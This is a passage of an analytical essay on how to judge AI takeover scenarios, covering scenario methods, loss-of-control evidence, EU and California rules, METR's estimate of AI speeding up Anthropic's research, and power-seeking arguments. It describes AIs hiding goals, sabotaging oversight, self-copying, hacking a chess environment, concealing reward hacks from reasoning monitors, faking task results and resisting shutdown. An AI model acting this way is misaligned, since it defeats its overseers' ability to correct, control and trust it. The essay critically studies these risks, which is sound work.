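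Some planners use probabilities. In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Millett presents two views. One is that managers should treat all the scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each, because scenarios are meant to avoid simply extending past trends. The other is that planners can use Bayesian probabilities, which express a degree of belief and openly include assumptions, imagination and expert judgement. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, a 2014 survey of the debate, rejects the idea that planners must choose one or the other. For takeover scenarios, it makes sense to ask first whether each key assumption has evidence behind it, and to attempt a probability only for scenarios that pass this test.

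### A plausibility rating for loss of control

Uuk and colleagues apply an explicit standard of plausibility to AI, which is unusual. They collected 19 studies of eight properties that matter for loss of control, including strategic deception, reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend) and an AI's ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers separately rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They call a property "highly plausible" if the evidence for it is good, "weakly plausible" if the evidence is weaker, and "speculative" if the evidence is very poor, whether it points for or against the property.

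Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible, including deception and reward hacking. Self-copying was rated speculative because the only two studies of it disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible, but more generous scores could have made it weakly plausible, and stricter ones made it highly implausible.

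Uuk and colleagues call a risk "weakly plausible" when the evidence points towards it but comes largely from artificial experiments. The term is easy to misread as "unlikely". None of the 19 studies did well on whether its result would hold in real use. Researchers may never be able to responsibly run a realistic enough test of the most dangerous abilities, so a reader who insists on one would have to call the danger speculative even if it were real.

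However, Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results. The evidence also covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it is only a starting point for judging the AI of late 2026. The researchers give no combined probability, because nobody has a validated model of how the eight properties interact or knows whether all eight would be enough for loss of control.

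### How a think tank and a government chose their scenarios

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios for policymakers. The team started with 25 factors that could shape AI's future, kept nine, and phrased each of those as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions give 512 possible sets of answers.

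The Centre for Future Generations then went through pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it rejected an arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a national security priority in that case. It also dropped some futures that it did not consider unlikely. One was a future in which anyone can download powerful models but there is no large-scale misuse, which the team thought had less to teach policymakers. It asked 20 outside experts to look for blind spots, and acknowledged that people will judge plausibility differently. The final set has five scenarios with ten endings, one of them called "Loss of Control". Each scenario lists its assumptions. The team considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it.

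Britain's Government Office for Science used a similar method for *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). For the first set of scenarios, developed in 2023, officials worked with more than 70 experts. They picked five uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They tested each outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. The June 2026 edition broadly keeps this approach, but splits one factor in two and rewrites the scenarios using newer evidence.

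"Take-Off", one of the 2026 scenarios, describes a gradual takeover except in its ending. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at nearly every intellectual task. The leading system conceals goals it picked up in training and sabotages work that might limit its freedom. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server. The United States and China are in an arms race, so the people in charge dismiss the concerns and give the system control of critical infrastructure. They also approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

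This future's inclusion in a government report shows that officials and their experts found it coherent and wanted to test policies against it, but not that they think it likely. The report does not assess likelihood, and it describes its scenarios as deliberately "stretching". The Centre's scenarios are also weaker support for *AI 2027* than they might appear, because the Centre's 20 experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, and it drew on one of Kokotajlo's earlier stories.

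### Testing a story from the inside

The AI Futures Project wrote *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* while preparing a scenario about how the American government should act. The paper challenges people who propose AI policies to write a plausible scenario in which their policy improves the world. Some of the faults this can expose are specific to policy proposals, such as offering little more than an appeal to democracy. But several of the paper's questions apply equally well to takeover scenarios.

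The simplest question is "what happens next?" The essay applies it to the goal of beating China to human-level AI by asking what the United States would do with a one-year lead. Cotra's outline leaves the question open at the last step, the seizure of power. *AI 2027* answers it with robot factories and a treaty, which makes the story more complete but gives critics more to dispute.

The world of a scenario should also be "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. A plan for an international AI agreement fails this test if it doesn't account for countries looking for ways out. In a takeover story, the main thing to check is why people fail to protect themselves. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders carry on because DeepCent is only two months behind. Galvanic's carelessness is less well explained, as Yudkowsky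 and Soares admit.

A reader commented under the essay that the test stops working with leaders like Donald Trump, whose decisions often seem to come from ego or whim. The AI Futures Project allows for some of this. It says people can act against their own interests out of ignorance or because they fail to coordinate, but the writer should then make the reason explicit. This rule makes sense for takeover stories, which nearly always need somebody to make a mistake. The group also uses tabletop exercises, in which each player pursues the interests of one role, to look for moves that a single writer would miss.

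Writing a story out can also expose inconsistencies. In one draft, the AI Futures Project had the United States and China agree to pause AI development, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, so it added a crash programme to build it. In a takeover story, the AI's abilities are the most important thing to check for consistency. *AI 2027*, for example, has to explain why OpenBrain can't control Agent-4's aims when Agent-4 can control Agent-5's, and it does offer an explanation. It would be a bad sign if an AI outwitted every monitor in one chapter, then made a basic mistake in the next only because the plot needed one.

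Finally, readers can ask "what if?" questions that change one assumption at a time. The essay suggests asking what would happen if alignment were much harder than expected, or if the chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator. If the story still holds after the change, it didn't depend on that assumption. The essay also suggests that people proposing modest policies ask how far they had to twist the expected course of events "into a pretzel" before the policy made any difference. Readers can similarly count how many lucky breaks the AI needed to succeed.

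Passing these tests is only a minimum. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. A client is right to demand a blueprint, but shouldn't award the contract just because the firm supplied one. Nor does a scenario's failure rule out its ending, because another route to that ending may not share the flaw.

The group also admits that scenarios have drawbacks. A story follows one path, and writing that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability" would be awkward, so readers can't tell which events the author felt sure about. They also can't easily tell which details the plot depends on, and may argue about minor ones. The group tried to reduce both problems in *AI 2027* with footnotes and long supplements. Writers can also grow more confident while still confused about the parts the story skipped, and vivid details can make both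 writers and readers attached to one version.

The AI Futures Project responds to that attachment by writing many scenarios with different starting points. This helps, but it does not remove the problem *Polyscene* describes in planning workshops, where participants usually produce only three to five narratives, drift towards futures that feel familiar, and let the first assumption they meet shape the narratives. Even ten scenarios could easily share a blind spot if their writers read and advise one another.

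### What regulators ask for

European and Californian rules now call for AI companies to consider loss of control, whether or not anyone has shown that it is likely.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign the Code to write "systemic risk scenarios" for each large-scale risk their most advanced models pose. These risks always include loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code names deception and power-seeking among the possible causes.

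The Code does not define plausibility. The bar for a scenario is low, since the risk only has to be one that "might materialise". The developer must then work out how the harm could come about and estimate its probability and severity, either as a numerical range or with a word such as "moderate". The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin.

The timing of the Code's assessments fits takeover stories less well. The Code requires lighter checks throughout a model's life and a full assessment before the model goes on the market, repeated after material changes to the model or its risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample company policy based mainly on the Code, also generally repeats the full assessment at least every six months, but only for the company's most capable models on the market. OpenBrain never released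 Agent-2, and it was already relying on Agent-4 for its own research when the trouble started. The Code was finalized in July 2025, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

California's SB 53 deals with internal deployment directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" (quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services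 (California Legislature, *SB 53*), every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

The law's standard, in the wording of a California Assembly committee analysis, is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This fits an explosion better than a gradual takeover, whose early steps may hurt nobody. The incident-reporting rules are a closer fit because they cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A hidden foothold could well qualify, but the company could report it only after finding it.

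METR's example framework shows how a company might try to satisfy both sets of rules. It includes a check before the company uses a model for significant internal operations, which is roughly the point where these scenarios begin.

### Could the stories make themselves come true?

Some critics say that nobody should publish takeover stories, because a language model trained on many accounts of treacherous superintelligence might act the same way in a similar position.

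The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that what a model reads matters less than its later training. In that training, developers reward the model for good answers and for solving problems. Claude 4, for instance, mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and not like a robot from a film.

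They also discuss the clearest evidence against them, a 2025 experiment by Hu and others at Anthropic. The researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents describing Claude as constantly reward hacking, and another on documents describing it as never doing so. The first version cheated more on a difficult task. Further training aimed at the model's behaviour greatly reduced the effect, although a slight increase remained in one condition, which nobody explained.

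The group argues on practical grounds that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", that companies could filter such stories out of the training data, and that if bad examples can corrupt an AI, good ones should be able to improve it.

For any single author, the best of these replies is probably that one more story adds very little to what models read. The argument from later training is less reassuring than it seems, because *AI 2027* supposes that later training gives Agent-4 the wrong aims. One reader also pointed out that a model might fall back on characters it has read about in situations its later training never covered. A real opportunity to take over would be such a situation. But this argument is about whether to publish takeover stories, and it can't make them less plausible. If the critics are right, misaligned aims have one more possible source.

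### A checklist for takeover stories

A reader can judge a takeover story by working through eight questions:

1. Do its authors claim that it could happen, that it is plausible, that it is likely, or that it is useful to plan against?
2. Which assumptions would stop the story if they failed, and could they all hold at once?
3. Could AI take over the company's research as fast as the story needs, and would the staff lose track of the work?
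4. Would the way companies train AI give it lasting aims that lead it to seek control?
5. Has anything like each step happened in real use, or only in an experiment built to produce it?
6. Would the people who could stop the AI see convincing evidence in time, and what reason would they have to carry on anyway?
7. How does control of a company become physical force that states can't overcome, and what would other capable AIs be doing meanwhile?
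8. How probable is it that all the key assumptions hold together, and what other routes lead to the same ending?

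## Checking the pace of AI progress the story needs

In the first step of a takeover scenario, the company hands its research to its AI. This step works only if AI does most of the research and the work goes faster than the staff can review it. It is easier to check than the later steps because there are figures for it. *AI 2027* gave dates for benchmark scores, revenue and the speed of research, and in November 2026 an outside group estimated how much faster one real company is moving.

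### How AI can speed up AI research

Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power ("compute") or by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Finding better algorithms takes researchers to think of ideas and write code, and additional compute to run experiments. AI can do part of the researchers' work. If that work produces a model that is better at research, the next improvement comes sooner, and so on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point of this loop as an AI that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself. The company says it hasn't reached that point but is delegating a growing share of development to AI.

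Faster researchers speed up the whole process by less than they speed up their own work. Suppose half of a company's progress comes from bigger training runs and half from better algorithms. Suppose also that staff time and experiments matter equally in the search for algorithms, so that the speed of the search is the square root of one times the square root of the other. (Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function.) Now AI makes the staff 1.7 times as productive, and nothing else changes:

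- The company finds better algorithms √1.7, or about 1.3, times as fast.
- The half of its progress that comes from algorithms grows from 0.5 to 0.65. The other half stays at 0.5.
- Overall progress is 1.15 times as fast.

To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, the half that comes from algorithms would have to grow from 0.5 to 1.2, a factor of 2.4. The staff would then have to be nearly six times (2.4²) as productive.

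This simplifies the reasoning in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She estimates that AI would have to make staff roughly four to nine times as productive to double overall progress. She raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, though she calls this very uncertain. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is much better than having nine extra colleagues.

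Thomas Kwa used the same kind of formula in a note that METR (2026) published in July. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI raises their code output eightfold, they become about 2.8 times as productive. That would make overall progress in the example above only about 1.3 times as fast. The 2.8 figure may be too high, since AI might write twice as much code as a person for the same job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

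The even split between algorithms and training compute is also a guess. If algorithms contribute 80% of progress, the staff in the example need to be about 3.5 times as productive, rather than nearly six times, which is still well above the 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress.

### Scoring a dated forecast

One way to score a dated forecast is to compare the time an event took with the time predicted. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion by October, after about six months, so by this measure real progress was roughly a third as fast as predicted.

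In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
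| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | A speed-up that was already noticeable in early 2025 | Behind pace, mainly because the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025 |
| Growth in compute | Steady growth, including larger training runs | Mostly on pace, but probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5's |

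The biggest miss in the table is on SWE-bench Verified, where the best model gained only 2.5 of the 13 points predicted. Respondents to a separate survey were also too optimistic, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. They thought the lower figures were the better guide. In July they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%.

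*AI 2027* has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Because they expected compute and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, which is an obvious weakness. They decided which sentences counted as predictions, what would satisfy them and how to average the results. This matters less for the numerical predictions, because they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and led with one of their less flattering averages. The bigger concern is the descriptive predictions, most of which they judged to be on pace. *AI 2027* said that coding agents in 2025 would work more like employees and take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack.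 Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't think many people had used agents that way, but they considered the spirit of the prediction correct. A sceptic could have marked it wrong, since employees need much less checking than those agents did. It would be fairer for critics to do the grading, using criteria that both sides agreed on before the results came in.

### The timelines models

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a forecasting model, which *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer titotal, criticized. The model relied heavily on METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, so the curve goes to infinity by a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings together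 take 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months, however short the tasks were at the start. The forecast therefore depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, for which there was little evidence.

titotal also pointed out that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model. They admitted the error, and it makes a big difference to their score. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the actual model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the faulty graph. Anyone who had relied on the graph would have expected much faster progress than the model predicted.

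By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues themselves said that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They said nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, and people who disagree about the shape of the curve can reach vastly different dates. They added a method based on revenue and another based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest form, the programmer method starts with programmers working twice as fast as they would without AI, which counts as a gain of 1. If the gain doubles every five months, it reaches 19 after about 21 months, in May 2028, which is when Kokotajlo would expect AI to be able to replace the programmers.

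All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the starting figure for the programmer method is very uncertain. A METR study measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because the people who benefited most from AI were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times.

During 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers was late 2029 at the start of the year, mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change partly to new data showing that time horizons were doubling faster, and partly to Kokotajlo's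 impression of Claude Opus 4.6, which persuaded him that a time horizon of one year would be enough instead of three. In August the two men still disagreed by more than two years, although they were working from the same data.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far about the first step is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked with Anthropic on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.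 The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

Outsiders can see only part of the evidence, an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of this index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Members of the METR team disagreed about the doubling.

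METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

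In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this is close to the tenfold gain she had calculated from the doubling. The polls only weakly support her figure, because people are poor judges of their own speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but doing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse.

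### What Anthropic redacted

Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other AI developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe in public: important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, Anthropic also removed the reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI. AI's share of the speed-up is the most important figure for the first step of a takeover story and one of the hardest for outsiders to check.

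METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it controlled its own conclusions. It also disclosed some reasons for caution. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable.

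The redactions also matter because a company may know about a speed-up well before anyone else does. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the same report called it plausible that the factor was already above two, and Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

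METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life", meaning hints that it might soon. So by October 2026, AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, but people were still in charge of its most important parts. We can't tell from METR's figure whether those people could still follow all of the work.

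### The new forecasts

Five days after METR's report came out, the *AI 2027* team published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It combined METR's doubling with METR's guess of 80% and concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The team calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

In February the same group had listed AI's effect on research as behind pace. The two results are compatible, because the February score covered 2025 and the new figure is for a single quantity in late 2026. But the change shows how quickly a judgment about the scenario can reverse. The new figure is also hard to compare with the numbers in the story, where OpenBrain's early speed-ups of 1.5 and 3 times apply only to algorithmic progress.

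Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over all human researchers, even the best in the world. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

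Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure. The general agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate, on Anthropic's data about how much of its research it has automated, or on what its staff say about their own productivity. An unusual year at one company could therefore skew them all. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They also had not worked out why their earlier model had been so wrong, which is a reason to be careful with its replacement.

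Other people who follow the subject closely were less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Expectations had been much lower only months before. In May, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

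### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic may only have been catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024. That year, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through extensive practice to work through problems before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose similarly, but not until late 2025. If AI were now doubling the speed of research on top of the 2024 increase, the industry's leading models should be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't. So nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic has had the same one-off gain later.

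Some of the public evidence fits this explanation. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR also accepts that an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look bigger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

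On the other side, Mowshowitz argues that progress did not jump once and then return to its old speed, because Anthropic's newest unreleased models keep to the faster trend. But nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a lasting change of speed, so the trend fits both explanations. The best evidence would be a direct account of what Anthropic's AI contributed. METR saw some of that evidence and concluded that AI was the main cause. That is a good reason to lean towards METR's view, though the 80% shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

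Even if METR is right, progress might not keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then speed up all the way to superintelligence. If AI labour has already doubled the pace of progress, some economists were wrong to think that a shortage of compute would prevent any large gain. The shortage could still limit progress later, once there is far more AI labour than there are computers to run its experiments. A slowdown would help people most if it came while they still understood the research.

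### Does the outside world set the pace?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests in the paper *AI as Normal Technology* that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Cotra summarises the idea in a conversation with him, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions to learn from its failures. That takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

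This objection is stronger against the last step of a takeover story, where armies and governments have to adopt AI, than against the first, because an AI company can test a new training method on its own computers without waiting for customers or regulators.

A bigger problem for the first step is that METR's doubling covers only well-specified tasks. Running a research programme also means deciding which questions are worth asking. If AI is weak at that, people will keep directing the research and have a better chance of understanding it.

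### What early accuracy says about the later steps

If *AI 2027* turns out to be right about the pace of progress, its authors' next forecast of the pace should be taken more seriously. Its accuracy about pace would be much weaker evidence about whether an AI would want power or whether people would fail to stop it. Successful predictions support a story only to the extent that rival stories would have led to different predictions, and someone who expects fast progress with obedient AI would have made much the same predictions about revenue and benchmarks.

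Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast and leads to a takeover, a 30% chance that it is fast and people stay in control, and a 50% chance that it is slow. The reader then sees evidence that is four times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow. To update, the reader multiplies the first two figures by four and rescales all three to add up to 100%. Takeover rises from 20% to 32%, fast progress under human control rises from 30% to 48%, and slow progress falls from 50% to 20%. Takeover has become more likely only because slow progress has become less likely, and the odds between the two fast scenarios are still two to three.

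The pace of progress affects the later steps indirectly. If a company makes two years' progress in one year, its staff have half as long to test each advance before the next. But this makes a takeover more likely only if the AI has aims it has reason to hide. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same plot until October 2027, so any prediction that comes true before then equally supports the ending in which people keep control and the one in which they die.

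## Checking whether the AI would seek control

An AI may have no interest in control, no matter how fast its research goes. In the second step of a takeover scenario, training must give the AI lasting aims that its developers didn't intend and that power would help it achieve. In the fifth step, the AI must pass those aims on to the models that replace it. In most scenarios, many copies of the AI must also work together.

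### How training can reward the wrong behaviour

In Cotra's 2022 story, training made Alex deceptive because the people who scored its work could be fooled. Stricter scoring might not have prevented this. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 tasks and earns one point for each task that looks solved. If it admits that it failed the other 20, it scores 80. If it fakes those 20, and the graders catch five and deduct a point for each, it scores 80 + 15 − 5 = 90.

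Stricter graders might catch 15 of the 20 fakes. Faking all 20 would then score 80 + 5 − 15 = 70, less than honesty would. But a model that could predict which five fakes the graders would miss, and faked only those, would score 85, still more than honesty would.

A model can cheat without having any aim of its own. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs. The earlier o1-preview tried to do so in 36% of 123 runs. As Ward points out, the models were pursuing the objective they had been given, so their cheating doesn't show that they had what a takeover needs, an aim that lasts beyond the game.

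*AI 2027* includes a speculative account of how such an aim could form. Training first gives Agent-3 the character of a helpful and honest assistant. Long training on difficult tasks then distorts that character. Agent-3 comes to see convenient wording as honest enough, or decides that being helpful matters more than being honest.

The same training teaches the model to gather information and resources and to impress people, at first as a way to be a better assistant. Repeating that reasoning every time takes effort and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit. The model now pursues resources for their own sake. By this stage it may also be playing the training game, like Cotra's Alex, in which case more training changes little. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare the model to a teenager who nods through a parent's lectures but remains unconvinced.

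### Does power help with almost any goal?

An AI might also seek power because it works out that power would be useful. Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later Nick Bostrom, argued that an AI with almost any goal has reason to keep running, to keep its goal unchanged and to gather resources. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. It supports a takeover only in combination with several other claims:

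1. The AI has goals about how the world turns out, and it chooses actions by how well they serve those goals.
2. For most such goals, taking control from people would work better than continuing to work under them.
3. The AI realises this and has a good enough chance of success to justify the risk.
4. It has no other aim, such as obeying people, that would stop it.

Alex Turner and colleagues gave the second claim some mathematical support in a 2021 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes gets a random value, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the right choice for three out of four possible goals. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be right for 99 goals out of 100.

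But developers train an AI to accept shutdown, among other things, rather than picking its goals at random. If that training works, it doesn't matter how many outcomes the AI could reach by avoiding shutdown. The mathematics also describes an agent that always makes the best choice for its goal, and a trained network might not come close to that.

In the 2024 paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems fall well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. One gap is scale. An AI could find extra computing time useful without having any reason to overthrow a government, just as someone saving for a house wants more money but has no plan to take over the bank.

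J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, tested the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that even agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards keeping their desires unchanged and keeping more choices open for later. He found no general lean towards gathering resources or self-preservation, and concluded that the argument supports Bostrom's fears only weakly.

People who worry about takeover can answer the point about random goals by arguing that training on long, difficult tasks rewards models that persist, gather resources and get around obstacles. Such training may therefore favour power-seeking more than choosing goals at random would. *AI 2027* relies on this argument and cites a later post by Turner on how power-seeking could become an aim in itself.

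It is harder to show that an AI that seeks a little power would also seek full control. The usual reply is that a misaligned AI can't safely settle for a little power, because its developers will retrain it or shut it down once they discover its aims. That is a good reason for an AI to seek more power if it has long-term aims, but not if it cares only about finishing today's task. The argument therefore depends on training having already produced long-term aims, and we can learn how often it does only by running experiments.

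### Concealment in Google's training run

One recent experiment on concealment was an accident. During a training run, Google's penalty for reward hacking also applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

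| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Reward hacks the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% of all hacks |
| Words associated with hacking | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |

If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common: for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run without this access to the model's thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

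The model lost points for mentioning a hack but could still earn them with the hack itself, so training discouraged the mention more than the hack. The model could therefore have learned to stop mentioning hacks without plotting anything. That silence would make a misaligned aim harder to find, but it isn't evidence that the model had one.

Google also tested the finished Gemini 4 Argon for behavior closer to scheming. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

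How reassuring it is that a model passes these tests depends on how well a schemer could hide. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and that a model which isn't scheming would always pass. A pass lowers that chance to about 5% if half of all schemers would fail the tests, but only to about 9% if one in ten would. More realistic temptations should catch more schemers. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) describes Siren, an Anthropic test based on this idea, which puts agents in realistic simulations designed to make them misbehave.

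### Can developers train the misbehaviour away?

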